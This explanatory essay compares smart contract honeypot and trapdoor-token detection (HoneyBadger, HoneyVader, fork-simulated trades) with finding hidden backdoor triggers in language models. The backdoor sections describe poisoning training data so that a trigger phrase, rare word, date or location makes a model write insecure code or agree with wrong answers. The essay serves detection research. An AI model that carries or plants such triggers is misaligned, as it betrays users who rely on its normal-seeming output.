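# What smart contract honeypot detection suggests about finding hidden triggers in AI models

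## Honeypot contracts and backdoored models

A honeypot contract is a program on a public blockchain that appears to give money away to anyone who first pays some in, but keeps the payment. A backdoored model is a neural network, such as a language model, that behaves normally until a particular input or circumstance, the trigger, activates behaviour that somebody planted in it. In both cases, someone hides a condition in software, and other people have to decide whether to trust the software before they meet the condition. No published study seems to compare the two problems, so the comparison is an inference from two separate literatures and holds only as far as contracts and models are alike.

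### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a computer program stored on a blockchain. The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine, which delivers the goods after the right payment and selection without a shopkeeper's approval. The blockchain is a network of many independent computers that run the same code and compare their answers. According to the article *Smart Contracts*, this makes it expensive to change a result by bribing or censoring the computers' owners.

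Programmers usually write contracts for Ethereum, the best-known blockchain of this kind, in a language called Solidity. A compiler turns this code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network executes. The author then sends a transaction to put the bytecode on the chain, after which nobody can edit it. The contract has an address, a balance of money, and a storage area that holds its data between calls.

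All of this is public. Anyone can download the bytecode, and the chain also records the function, inputs and time of every call to the contract. Anyone with a copy of the chain can read even the variables that the programmer marks "private". But a public contract can still be hard to understand. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (Huynh, Dau and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that nearly 99% of Ethereum contracts have no published source code, which leaves only bytecode to read. Among the tokens on Uniswap, the large exchange studied in the paper, the share without source code was about 23%.

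### Honeypot contracts and trapdoor tokens

Torres, Steichen and State (2019), in *The Art of The Scam*, gave the first systematic account of honeypot contracts and built a scanner, HoneyBadger, to find them. They define a honeypot as a contract that seems to leak its funds to any user who sends it additional money, but traps that money so that nobody except perhaps the contract's author can retrieve it. The fraud has three phases. The author deploys a contract with an apparent flaw and baits it with money. A victim tries to exploit the flaw by sending the required sum, and fails. The author then withdraws the bait and the victim's money.

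One example of a honeypot contract has a function that compares the caller's payment with the contract's balance. If the payment is at least as large, the function pays out the whole balance plus the payment. Suppose the contract holds 1 ether, Ethereum's currency. A reader of the code expects to send 1 ether and receive 2. But Ethereum adds an incoming payment to the balance before the code runs, so the function compares 1 with 2 and pays nothing.

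The victim of a honeypot contract reads its code almost correctly and intends to take somebody else's money. Honeypot creators need such readers, so they often upload their source code to Etherscan, a website for browsing the Ethereum blockchain, where people will notice the supposed vulnerability, according to *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019).

A trapdoor token targets a different group of people. A token is a smart contract that records how many units of an asset each holder owns. Most tokens on Ethereum follow a standard called ERC-20, which fixes the names of the basic functions, such as "transfer", but lets the token's author write the code inside them. People trade new tokens through an exchange pool, a contract that holds reserves of the new token and an established currency, usually ether. Investors buy by paying ether into the pool, which transfers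 tokens to them, and sell by transferring the tokens back to the pool in exchange for ether.

Huynh and colleagues define a trapdoor token as one whose malicious code lets investors buy but prevents them from getting the profit they expect. Each purchase adds ether to the pool and raises the token's price, which makes the token look successful. The token's author then empties the pool. Unlike a honeypot contract, which displays a false loophole to people with some experience, a trapdoor token conceals its malicious code from novices and automated trading programs, neither of which is attempting theft.

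Trapdoor tokens have also taken far more money than honeypot contracts. Torres and colleagues estimated that the honeypot contracts they found had made a little over $90,000 in profit. Huynh and colleagues identified 11,943 trapdoor tokens on Uniswap between 2020 and early 2023, and calculated that they had taken about $1.16 billion from some 268,000 investor addresses. *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one token, Squid Game, cost its buyers more than $3.3 million.

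Wu and colleagues use the term "trap tokens" for what many detection websites call honeypots. Honeypot contracts are separate from two other things called honeypots, which are decoy computers that defenders set up to lure and study intruders, and tempting test scenarios in which researchers watch whether an AI system will misbehave.

### The AquaDrops token

AquaDrops, one of the tokens that Huynh and colleagues took apart, shows how little code a trap needs. At first glance its transfer function looks normal. Before moving any tokens, however, it calls a second function, whose logic comes to this:

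```
before a transfer from A to B:
    if B is the exchange pool:
        stop with an error unless A is on the approved list
```

Only one line in the contract adds anyone to the approved list. It runs once, when the author deploys the contract, and adds the author's address.

When an investor buys AquaDrops, the pool is the sender and the investor is the recipient, so the condition in the second line is false and the purchase goes through. If the investor then sends some tokens to a friend, the recipient is again not the pool, so that transfer also works. The recipient is the pool only in a sale, and the contract then checks whether the seller's address is on the list. The author can sell, but the investor's address is not on the list, so the contract cancels the investor's sale with the message "something went wrong".

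Ethereum addresses are 160 bits long, so about 10<sup>48</sup> are possible, and exactly one can sell this token. The trap is also active from the start, with no later step needed to activate it.

### Backdoored models

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a language model as a long list of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they then stay the same from one prompt to the next. When a user types something, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a row of numbers, and passes the rows through layers of arithmetic with the weights. The intermediate results, called activations, are different for every input.

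Anybody who downloads a model can inspect all its weights, much as anybody can inspect a contract's bytecode, but the weights are less helpful. The condition in AquaDrops corresponds to a specific comparison instruction that a program can locate. A network has no such instruction for its trigger, only weights that together have that effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a backdoor as easy to define "behaviorally", as a rare input that makes the model switch its pattern of response, and the mechanism that connects the input to the switch as less clear.

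A backdoored model that writes computer programs might produce safe code until a request contains a certain phrase in a docstring, the short description at the top of a function. It then writes code that skips the check of a website's security certificate, so an impostor could pose as the site. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives this as a typical case. The phrase is the trigger, and researchers call the unsafe behaviour the payload.

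An attacker can plant such a backdoor by poisoning the training data, inserting the phrase into a fraction of the examples and replacing their good answers with bad ones. The model learns to answer badly when the phrase is present and normally when it is absent. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. In Khilar's experiments, the payload was agreement with a user's wrong answer to a factual question. A working backdoor had a success rate near 1.00, and a stealthy one left clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88, so an owner who looked only at ordinary performance would not notice it.

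Triggers take many forms, and a search for one suspicious phrase would miss several of them. The experiments in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used single rare words, such as "flummoxed" and "widdershins", and the triggered and clean prompts differed only in that word. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) recounts that in models that work on code, the trigger may be a few lines of dead code, which has no effect on the program. A trigger can also be a circumstance. The model in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) learned to write secure code in a 2024 condition and insecure code in a 2025 condition. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes triggers such as a user's location in Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, or a request in French. *You Are the Trigger*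 (2026) lists work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or further training of the model.

### Harm by default and harm by exception

AquaDrops and the code-writing model both contain a rare condition. In AquaDrops, the condition protects the author from a trap that catches everyone else. In the model, the condition triggers the harm, so nearly every input gets a proper answer. This difference matters more for detection than any similarity in how the two are built. A tester who knows nothing about either will run into the AquaDrops trap on the first attempt to buy a little from a fresh address and sell it, but will get a good program when they ask the model for one.

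Most known trapdoor tokens resemble AquaDrops in this respect. In *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,121 tokens that organisers had promoted on Telegram and classed 1,492 as traps, based on simulated trades. In 1,095 of these, a new account that had bought the token could not complete the two ordinary steps of a sale, approving it and then making it, even immediately after buying. Another 191 allowed an immediate sale but blocked one a few seconds later. The remaining 206 allowed the sale but took more than 90% of its value as a fee. Cernera and colleagues also identified 4,039 privileged addresses across 1,100 tokens, an average of under four per token, and confirmed that these could buy and sell freely.

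Those proportions overstate how well an ordinary trade works as a test, because they leave out any trap that no simulated trade exposed. Huynh and colleagues had a better check, a list of 1,859 trapdoor tokens that somebody else had compiled by reading source code. Simulated trades exposed 1,676 of them. Even this list is biased in the same direction, since its compilers began with tokens that at most one holder had ever managed to sell. The claim that trapdoor tokens usually do harm by default is therefore well supported for the tokens researchers know about, but less so for the rest.

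Sampling a model's ordinary behaviour tells a tester very little about a hidden trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. The experimenters had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, hoping it would reproduce something from its poisoned training. Only one text, a question about a book title, had any connection with the backdoor, and that question would not have triggered it. This result comes from one model and one search method. Guessing the trigger is also unlikely to work. The main model in Khilar's study has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible four-token sequences, and an outsider would not know that the trigger is four tokens long.

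Some tokens can be sold normally until their creator changes the contract's settings. Connective, another of Huynh and colleagues' cases, allowed selling at first. Its contract contained a switch that only the creator could operate, through a function with the harmless name "useCoolDown", and the creator later used it to stop everyone else from selling. The creator of the token EVGR let people trade in any quantity, then cut the maximum transfer to 1. Dollar Millionaire started with selling fees of 1% and 6%. Its creator later raised the 1% fee to 99%, which brought the total to 105% and left sellers with nothing. Anyone who tested these tokens early by buying and selling them would have found nothing wrong.

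Tokens of this sort are closer to backdoors, because the trap stays dormant while people examine it. Cernera and colleagues ran into this limit when 183 tokens on Huynh and colleagues' list passed the simulated trades. They inspected a sample of these tokens and found two main reasons: in some, the owner had never activated the restriction, and in others, the owner blacklists buyers one by one after they buy.

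A switch that the owner flips after deployment is still much more visible than a trigger in a model. The bytecode contains the variable that blocks sales and the function that changes it, and the chain records the owner's call to that function. A backdoored model's trigger arrives in somebody's input, and no public ledger records those inputs. Anyone who happens to type the right phrase can also set off a backdoor, whereas only the owner can flip the switch.

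Many contracts combine the two designs. Of the 11,943 trapdoor tokens in Huynh and colleagues' collection, 11,549 contained AquaDrops-type code, which checks the trader's address against a list, and 7,788 contained code for suspending all trade. The scam needs only one working restriction, and a token may contain several that its author never uses.

### Precision, recall and false negatives

Researchers in both fields evaluate their detectors with the same measures. If 1,000 tokens include 100 traps, and a detector flags 90 tokens, 72 of which are traps, its precision, the share of flagged tokens that are traps, is 72 out of 90, or 80%. Its recall, the share of traps that it flags, is 72 out of 100, or 72%. The other 28 traps are false negatives, which the detector labels as clean, and a buyer who relies on it will lose money on them.

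Improving one of the two measures tends to worsen the other. A detector that flagged every owner-operated switch would catch Connective, which would raise its recall, but it would also flag the Lido DAO token, whose creator can use such a switch to suspend transfers. Lido ranked 57th among cryptocurrencies when Huynh and colleagues examined it. They found no sign of malice, though they considered the risk real.

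Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because a researcher can check the alarms by hand and count the mistakes. Measuring recall requires knowing which traps the detector missed, and nobody has a full list of the traps on a blockchain with millions of contracts. Researchers who study backdoors usually solve this problem by planting the backdoors themselves. In the experiments on rare trigger words, for instance, researchers planted the same eight backdoors in each of four models, so they knew the right answer in advance. But recall measured this way applies only to the kinds of backdoor that researchers have thought of planting, and a real attacker could use another kind.

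## Scanning all deployed contracts with symbolic execution

Anyone can obtain a full list of the contracts on Ethereum, so a program that can check one contract for traps from its bytecode can in principle check them all. Torres and colleagues made the first attempt to do this for honeypots with their scanner, HoneyBadger. They collected 24 honeypots that others had exposed in blog posts and public code collections, sorted the tricks into eight techniques, and wrote a detection rule for each.

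Torres and colleagues found that some pairs of honeypots using the same technique had bytecode that was only 11% similar, so comparing new contracts with the bytecode of known honeypots would have missed too many. HoneyBadger's rules therefore describe what a contract does with money, which the tool must first work out from the bytecode.

### From bytecode to paths

HoneyBadger first splits the bytecode into basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run from beginning to end because no jump leads into or out of the middle. The blocks and the possible jumps between them form the control-flow graph, which shows every route the program could take. An if-statement appears in the graph as a fork. A path is a route from the start of the program to one of its ends.

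Running the contract on a few test payments shows only the paths those payments take. Symbolic execution covers many payments at once by replacing the concrete payment with a symbol, say *v*. Each instruction then produces a formula. If the program doubles the payment and subtracts 1, the result is 2*v* − 1. At a fork, the engine follows both branches and records what must be true on each, such as *v* > 10 on one and *v* ≤ 10 on the other. The constraints collected along a path are its path condition.

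A constraint solver then checks whether any values satisfy the path condition. If the condition is *v* > 10 and *v* < 20, the solver can return 11, so the path is feasible. If the condition is *v* > 10 and *v* < 5, no value works, so the path is infeasible and the program can never follow it.

HoneyBadger uses the Z3 solver and a modified version of the symbolic execution engine from Oyente, an earlier scanner for programming errors in contracts. Torres and colleagues limited Z3 to one second per query, symbolic execution to 30 minutes per contract, and each loop to ten iterations. For each path, the engine records what the contract writes to storage and every call it makes, including the recipient and the amount of money.

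### A payout that can never happen

Symbolic execution tools usually drop infeasible paths to save time, since an error on a path that nobody can take does no damage. HoneyBadger continues along them because some honeypots have their bait on an infeasible path.

The honeypot from the previous section, which appears to pay out its whole balance to anyone who matches it, uses the technique that Torres and colleagues call balance disorder. Its logic is:

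```
when someone pays in v:
    if v >= balance:
        send (balance + v) to the caller
```

Suppose the author has left 1 ether in the contract as bait. A victim sends 1 ether, expecting the program to compare 1 with 1. But the network has already added the payment to the balance, so the program compares 1 with 2. A larger payment fails in the same way, because if the victim sends 5 ether, the program compares 5 with 6.

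No payment can win the bait. If the bait is *b* and the payment is *v*, the balance at the moment of the check is *b* + *v*, so the condition is *v* ≥ *b* + *v*, which simplifies to *b* ≤ 0. The condition therefore doesn't depend on the payment, and it is true only when the contract holds no bait and there is nothing to win.

The block that contains the payout is therefore infeasible. An engine that skipped it would find a function that accepts money and does nothing else of interest. HoneyBadger executes the block anyway and obtains the transfer amount as a formula. Its rule for balance disorder raises an alarm when an infeasible block transfers the amount used as the lure, which is the contract's balance plus the caller's payment. An honest programmer has little reason to write such a transfer. Torres and colleagues could check 20 of the rule's alarms against source code, and all 20 were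 correct.

### The money filter and the eight rules

Before applying any rule, HoneyBadger discards contracts that cannot both receive and send money, since these could not be honeypots. A contract can receive money if some execution path accepts a payment above zero without cancelling the transaction. It can send money if it contains a transfer of a non-zero amount, or a path on which it destroys itself and sends out its balance.

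The remaining contracts go through all eight rules. Balance disorder relies on a misunderstanding of how Ethereum works. The next four techniques in the table exploit quirks of the Solidity compiler, and the last three exploit what the Etherscan website omits or pushes out of view.

| Technique | How the trap works | What raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Balance disorder | The payment raises the balance that it has to match. | An infeasible block would send the caller the balance plus the payment. |
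| Inheritance disorder | The code has two variables named "owner". Paying in changes one, but withdrawals depend on the other. | The program stores the caller's address where no condition or transfer uses it, and a payout depends on a different stored address. |
| Skip empty string literal | A compiler bug drops an empty text from a list of arguments. The others move up one place, which sends the payout to the owner. | A call supplies fewer arguments than the function expects, and the function then makes a call to an address taken from them. |
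| Type deduction overflow | A counter that cannot exceed 255 ends a loop early. The payout is at most 255 wei, and 1 ether is 10<sup>18</sup> wei. | The amount of a transfer is a sum or product cut down to 8 bits. |
| Uninitialised struct | Recording a player's guess overwrites the secret number that the guess has to match. | A payout depends on a record that starts at the contract's first storage position. |
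| Hidden state update | The author changes a stored value through a second contract. The call carries no money, so Etherscan does not display it. | A payout depends on a stored value that another function can change without a transfer of money. |
| Hidden transfer | A long run of spaces pushes part of the code out of Etherscan's window. | One path sends the whole balance to a stored address and then to the caller. |
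| Straw man contract | The published code includes a harmless helper contract, but the program really calls a different one, which blocks the withdrawal. | One path makes two calls in a row to different addresses, in a pattern that lets the helper interfere with the caller's payout. |

Some of these rules are much more specific than others. Transferring a number that has been cut down to 8 bits is unusual in a contract. But many legitimate contracts have a payout that depends on a switch, such as a lottery that its operator can close, so the rule for hidden state updates is bound to raise false alarms. The rule for inheritance disorder is indirect because it relies on the traces that two variables with the same name leave in storage. A reader can easily spot the shared name in the source code, but the compiler discards the names and the inheritance.

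Scanners that look for genuine programming errors can mistake the bait for a real flaw. *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2019) found 15 contracts that HoneyBadger had flagged as only seeming open to reentrancy, while three such scanners reported the flaw as real. In a reentrancy attack, the attacker's program calls a contract again before the contract has updated its records, withdrawing the same money repeatedly. A straw man contract often appears to have this flaw, but the code that stops the attack is in the helper, which tools that analyse one contract at a time do not examine.

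### Two million contracts

Torres and colleagues downloaded the bytecode of 2,019,434 contracts created between August 2015 and October 2018. More than 92% were exact copies of others, which left 151,935 different programs. HoneyBadger took 142 seconds per contract on average, with a median of 31 seconds, and finished 98% of them within the time limit. At that average, analyzing them all takes about 250 days on one processor core, or roughly one day on the 240 cores available if each handled one contract at a time.

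The money filter left 48,487 contracts, or 32%, and the rules flagged 460 of those as honeypots, or 690 counting identical copies on the chain. Etherscan had source code for 323 of the 460, and Torres and colleagues read it to check whether the contract used the technique HoneyBadger had reported. It did in 282 cases, a precision of 87%. All 41 false alarms came from three rules: hidden state updates (30), inheritance disorder (7) and straw man contracts (4).

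The scan did not measure recall. HoneyBadger flagged all 24 of the honeypots its rules were based on, but that is weak evidence that it would catch others. Estimating recall would have required looking for honeypots among the contracts HoneyBadger had not flagged, and reading a random sample of those would have been slow and turned up very few. Torres and some of his co-authors soon found a quicker way to search.

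### A classifier trained on the scan's results

Camino, Torres and colleagues (2019) replaced the handwritten rules with machine learning in *A Data Science Approach for Detecting Honeypots in Ethereum*. They measured a set of features for each contract and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which combinations of features go with which label.

The features came in three groups. The first described the source code, including its number of lines and the compiler version. The second summarised the contract's transactions, including their number, the money they carried and how long the activity lasted. The third described the flow of money. For each transaction, Camino and colleagues recorded who sent it, whether it failed, and whose balance went up or down, then counted how often each combination occurred.

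By far the most useful feature was one of these combinations, in which the creator's balance falls and the contract's balance rises because the creator is depositing the bait. But 29 of the known honeypots had no deposit from their creator, and some of those used the first victims' money to attract more victims.

Camino and colleagues labeled 295 contracts as honeypots, counting those the earlier study had confirmed and their identical copies. They treated the other 158,568 contracts with source code as harmless, though nobody had checked most of them. Their classifier, XGBoost, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the ones before it, and estimates the probability that each contract is a honeypot.

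On contracts kept out of training, a randomly chosen honeypot scored higher than a randomly chosen other contract about 97% of the time. Most of the detector's alarms could still be false, because there were more than 500 other contracts for every honeypot. Wrongly flagging just 1% of those contracts would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms, more than five times the number of real honeypots.

Camino and colleagues then tested whether the classifier could recognise a technique it had not been trained on. For each of the eight techniques, they removed its honeypots from the training data and counted how many of them the retrained classifier found. Recall was 91% overall, ranging from 85% for balance disorder (17 of 20) to 100% for type deduction overflow (4 of 4). By contrast, HoneyBadger finds a technique only if it has a rule for that technique or for a similar one.

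The features probably explain this result. A honeypot author who invents a new trick still has to deposit bait, publish code short enough for a victim to read, and wait for someone to pay. The classifier can detect these signs without any information about the trick. But since the test data contained only honeypots, the test doesn't measure how many false alarms the classifier would raise at that recall.

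In the last experiment, Camino and colleagues used the classifier to choose which contracts to read themselves. They trained ten versions of it, ranked the unlabelled contracts by their average score, and read the top 100. They found 57 new honeypots. Fifty used one of the eight known techniques, and the other seven used one of two techniques that had no rule.

In six of the seven, the source code prepares a transfer to the caller but lacks the final pair of parentheses needed to execute it. The compiler usually removes the preparation, so the bytecode contains no transfer, not even on an infeasible path. The lure exists only in the source code, so no rule that works from bytecode alone could find it.

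The seventh contract stores its owner's address under the name "Stephen" and has a function that seems to let anyone who pays become the owner. In that function, one "e" in the name is a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as the Latin one, so the victim's address goes into a separate entry and the original owner remains in control.

### An upper limit on HoneyBadger's recall

The 57 new honeypots give a rough estimate of how much HoneyBadger missed. Among contracts with source code, HoneyBadger found 282 confirmed honeypots and the later search added 57, for a total of 339. If the 57 are all different programs, HoneyBadger's recall on unique contracts with source code was at most 282/339, or about 83%. Neither study reports this figure, but it follows from their counts. The same calculation works for each technique.

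| Technique | Confirmed HoneyBadger finds | False alarms | Later finds by Camino and colleagues | HoneyBadger's recall, at most | Classifier's recall with this technique left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance disorder | 20 | 0 | 1 | 95% | 85% |
| Inheritance disorder | 41 | 7 | 13 | 76% | 91% |
| Skip empty string literal | 9 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Type deduction overflow | 4 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 100% |
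| Uninitialised struct | 32 | 0 | 6 | 84% | 95% |
| Hidden state update | 134 | 30 | 16 | 89% | 91% |
| Hidden transfer | 12 | 0 | 8 | 60% | 92% |
| Straw man contract | 30 | 4 | 5 | 86% | 90% |
| Two techniques without a rule | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0% | not tested |
| All | 282 | 41 | 57 | 83% | 91% |

Most of the known misses were variants of tricks that HoneyBadger already had rules for. The rule for hidden transfers never raised a false alarm on a contract with source code, yet it missed at least 8 of 20. It requires a path that sends the balance to a stored address and then to the caller, so it would not match a version whose hidden code simply stops the caller.

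The true recall could be far below 83%, because Camino and colleagues read only 100 of more than 158,000 unlabelled contracts. Each honeypot among the unread contracts further down the ranking would lower the figure, and another 57 would bring it to 71%. The estimate also leaves out every contract without source code, including 137 that HoneyBadger flagged but nobody could check.

The ranking may be biased in HoneyBadger's favour. The classifier was trained on HoneyBadger's confirmed finds, so the contracts it ranks highest are those that resemble them. The training data also included every honeypot that HoneyBadger had missed, labelled as harmless, which trained the classifier to give such contracts low scores. The tests with one technique left out have the same problem, since all eight techniques came from HoneyBadger's list. The seven honeypots with new tricks show that the classifier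 can go beyond its labels to some extent, but not how far. Both detectors could miss a honeypot that combines a new trick with an unusual money flow.

The classifier also needs a history, and a new contract has almost none. Torres and colleagues found that about 55% of the honeypots that caught somebody did so within 24 hours of going online. HoneyBadger can analyse the bytecode as soon as the contract is on the chain.

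### Looking for who can profit

Norouzi (2023), in *The Greed Trap*, tried to rely less on known tricks by starting from the purpose of a honeypot. Whatever the trick, the contract must accept money from anyone and let only its owner take money out. Her tool, HoneyVader, therefore uses symbolic execution to work out who can profit.

HoneyVader first analyzes the code that runs once, when the author deploys the contract. This code often stores the author's address, which identifies the owner, but HoneyBadger does not analyze it. HoneyVader then examines every feasible way for money to leave the contract. For each one, it checks that the money goes to the owner or a fixed address, or that only the owner or a fixed address can order the payment. Finally, it checks that nobody can replace the owner.

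Many honest contracts pass this test too. One of Norouzi's examples is a bulletin board where anyone can pay to post a message and only the owner can collect the fees. Nothing in its code would lead a visitor to expect to make money. HoneyVader therefore also requires a false promise, which can be either a transfer to someone other than the owner or a change of owner, where the promised event can never happen.

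A lottery contract that used none of HoneyBadger's eight techniques shows how this works. In Norouzi's simplified version, the function for buying a ticket first requires the number of tickets sold to be below the maximum, then pays out the prize only if that number equals the maximum. Both conditions cannot be true at once, so nobody can win, and only the owner ever receives money from the contract. HoneyVader does not need a description of this trick, because it only has to establish that the prize is on an infeasible path.

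Norouzi ran HoneyVader on 375,962 unique contracts. It could identify an owner in 16,687 of them and found 4,399 in which only the owner could profit. Of these, 139 also contained a false promise. Source code was available for 65 of the 139, and she confirmed 59 of those 65 as honeypots, a precision of about 90%. Among the contracts from HoneyBadger's original scan, HoneyVader found seven honeypots that HoneyBadger had missed. Five used known techniques and two used a new one. Some of the seven may be among the 57 that the classifier had already found, so adding all seven to the recall estimate could count some twice.

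The comparison also cast doubt on some of HoneyBadger's confirmed finds. Norouzi judged that 13 of the 32 uninitialised-struct contracts were not honeypots, and she saw that users had withdrawn money from five of the 13. The original check tested whether the code contained the reported technique, not whether the contract took users' money. If Norouzi is right about all 13, HoneyBadger's precision falls from 87% to 83%.

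HoneyVader cannot replace HoneyBadger, however, because it covers only contracts that are traps from the moment of deployment. That excludes hidden state updates and straw man contracts, which account for 164 of the 282 confirmed honeypots. Of the contracts that use the other six techniques, it found the false promise in only 39, about a third. It missed every case of skip empty string literal and hidden transfer in that set because its engine could not handle an older Solidity command for cancelling a transaction.

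The two tools also fail in different ways when symbolic execution misses part of a contract. Most of HoneyBadger's rules need one suspicious path, so it can miss a honeypot if that path is unexplored. HoneyVader has to establish that every payout benefits the owner, so it can mistake an honest contract for a honeypot if it misses a payout that does not, as Norouzi acknowledges.

### Ageing tools

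Unexplored paths became more common as Ethereum changed. di Angelo, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode*, ran 12 scanners on 248,328 contracts that represented everything deployed up to January 2022. One scanner, Oyente, was the source of HoneyBadger's engine. It could not process the SHR instruction, which an Ethereum upgrade added shortly after the period that HoneyBadger's scan covered.

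By the end of the study period, almost every new contract contained this instruction and executed it at the start of nearly every call to select the function the caller wanted. Oyente reported no errors about it. Its symbolic execution checks flagged few of the recent contracts, probably because the analysis stopped near the beginning, and a user could have mistaken the lack of warnings for safety. Its one check that only searches the bytecode for a pattern raised more and more false alarms about a bug that an Ethereum upgrade had made obsolete years earlier.

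di Angelo and colleagues did not test HoneyBadger, which targets scams instead of programming errors. But since it uses the same engine, its published version probably has the same weakness, and the recall estimate of at most 83% should not be carried over to contracts written after 2018. HoneyVader's engine comes from HoneyBadger, and Norouzi reports that it covered more than 90% of the code in only 32% of her contracts. Torres and colleagues had achieved 91% coverage on average. Newer instructions may be part of the reason.

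Maian, another of the 12 scanners, looks for contracts that accept money but have no way to pay it out, so it has to consider every path. It could not process SHR either, so it missed more and more payouts, and its false reports of locked money increased.

### Few paths, explicit branches and lost money

The method depends on contracts being small. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches can have about a billion paths, too many to follow one by one. HoneyBadger explored a median of 105 paths per contract, fewer than the 128 that seven such branches would produce, and at most 8,037. Contracts stay short partly because Ethereum charges for every instruction and limits the computation each transaction may use, which also limits the size of deployable programs.

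Symbolic execution also depends on branches being explicit. When a payout is conditional, the bytecode contains a comparison and a jump, and the engine can copy the condition into a formula for the solver, so nobody has to guess which inputs to try. HoneyBadger failed to detect the missing-parentheses trick because it leaves neither a branch nor a transfer in the bytecode.

Finally, the harm is known in advance. A honeypot takes ether, and ether leaves a contract through only a few kinds of instruction, which a scanner can list. The money filter could therefore remove 68% of the contracts before any rule ran, and HoneyVader could find a rigged lottery without a description of the trick.

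The same definition of harm makes these tools poorly suited to detecting trapdoor tokens. A buyer of AquaDrops pays the exchange pool, so the token contract doesn't have to receive or send any ether. If it doesn't, HoneyBadger's filter would discard it before applying any rules, even though buyers cannot sell their tokens.

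## Testing tokens by simulated buying and selling

The simplest way to find out whether a token is a trap is to buy some and try to sell it. Because a blockchain is public, a tester can do this without risking real money by copying the chain to a private computer and trading on the copy. This method, called fork simulation, shows how the token's contract would have handled the same trade on the real chain at the moment of copying.

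### One simulated trade

Cernera and colleagues wrote HoneyCheck, a fork simulation tool, and ran it on the 2,121 tokens they had collected from Telegram. Most of these tokens were on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum. Suppose HoneyCheck tests a token whose exchange pool holds 100 ether and 1,000,000 tokens. The test has seven steps.

1. HoneyCheck copies the chain as it stood at a chosen block, one of the batches in which the network processes transactions. It creates a new account on the copy and gives it some ether.
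2. It calculates how many tokens the account should get for its money. The pool sets prices by keeping the product of its two reserves constant. If the account pays in 0.1 ether, the pool's tokens should fall from 1,000,000 to 100 × 1,000,000 / 100.1, or about 999,001. The account should therefore receive about 999 tokens, ignoring the exchange's own small fee.
3. The account buys, and HoneyCheck reads its token balance. If the balance is 949, the token's contract has kept 50 of the 999 tokens, a fee of about 5%.
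4. The account approves the sale, which gives the exchange permission to take the tokens out of its wallet.
5. HoneyCheck can let some time pass by adding blocks to the copy.
6. It calculates how much ether the tokens should now fetch, based on the pool's new reserves.
7. The account tries to sell all its tokens, and HoneyCheck compares the ether it receives with the amount expected.

HoneyCheck treats it as a sign of a trap if the approval or the sale fails, which leaves the buyer holding the tokens, or if the trade goes through but nearly all of its value disappears.

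Many legitimate tokens limit the size of single trades to stop large holders from moving the price. A large test trade could exceed such a limit and make a legitimate token look like a honeypot. Cernera and colleagues therefore spent only 0.1% of the pool's liquidity on each test, with a minimum of $10.

The method does not require source code or knowledge of how the trap works. For 112 of the Telegram tokens, the simulated account could not even approve a sale. None of these contracts had published source code, so Cernera and colleagues could only guess at the mechanism, but the test still showed that a buyer would be unable to sell.

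### Waiting ten seconds

For each token, Cernera and colleagues copied the chain at the first block after the Telegram announcement, so the simulated buyer faced the same conditions as real buyers. Of the 1,095 tokens that prevented the buyer from selling immediately, 983 blocked the sale itself and 112 blocked the approval.

They then repeated the test with a pause before the sale. A one-second pause exposed 62 more tokens. Lengthening the pause to five seconds raised that number to 187, and ten seconds raised it to 191. Pauses of 30 seconds, one minute and ten minutes exposed no additional tokens.

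The contracts that Cernera and colleagues inspected from this group record the time of each purchase and cancel any sale attempted too long afterward. An automated test that buys and immediately sells would therefore succeed, even though a person who took a minute to decide would be blocked. Such a test would have missed 191 of the 1,286 tokens that blocked approval or sale, or about one in seven.

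Some legitimate tokens do the opposite and make buyers wait between trades to discourage automated trading. GoPlus' *Response Details*, the documentation of a commercial token scanner, warns that this waiting period can interfere with the scanner's simulated trades and make the token seem impossible to sell. Selling immediately can therefore produce false alarms as well as misses. A tester can easily try several delays on a private copy, but the longest delay in the experiment was ten minutes, so it would have missed a trap that closed an hour after purchase.

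Of the 206 tokens that took more than 90% of the value as a fee, 180 took it at purchase and 26 at sale. Buyers of a token named VAULT, for example, received tokens only if the creator had approved their addresses in advance. In the first rush after the announcement, buyers using 33 unapproved addresses paid about $1,589 in total and received no tokens.

Other testers have chosen thresholds lower than HoneyCheck's 90%. Huynh and colleagues treated a fee above 30% as a failed trade, while *Summary Flags*, the documentation for Honeypot.is, another commercial scanner, describes a token as effectively a honeypot when its fees are generally above 50%. A token with a 60% fee would fail both of those tests but pass HoneyCheck's. The choice of threshold probably made little difference for the Telegram tokens, because they charged moderate fees, no fees, or fees close to 100%.

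### Checking a failed sale against the code

A sale can fail even if nobody set a trap, because the pool may be empty or an honest creator may not have opened trading yet. Huynh and colleagues built a tool, TrapdoorAnalyser, that also requires evidence from the token's source code.

Its trade test is simpler than HoneyCheck's. It moves up to 1,000 tokens from the pool to a test account, then tries to send half of them back, and keeps the error log if either transfer fails. The tool also searches the source code for variables that can stop a transfer or reduce its amount. Such a variable is suspicious if the token's creator can change it through a restricted function, or if another contract can change it.

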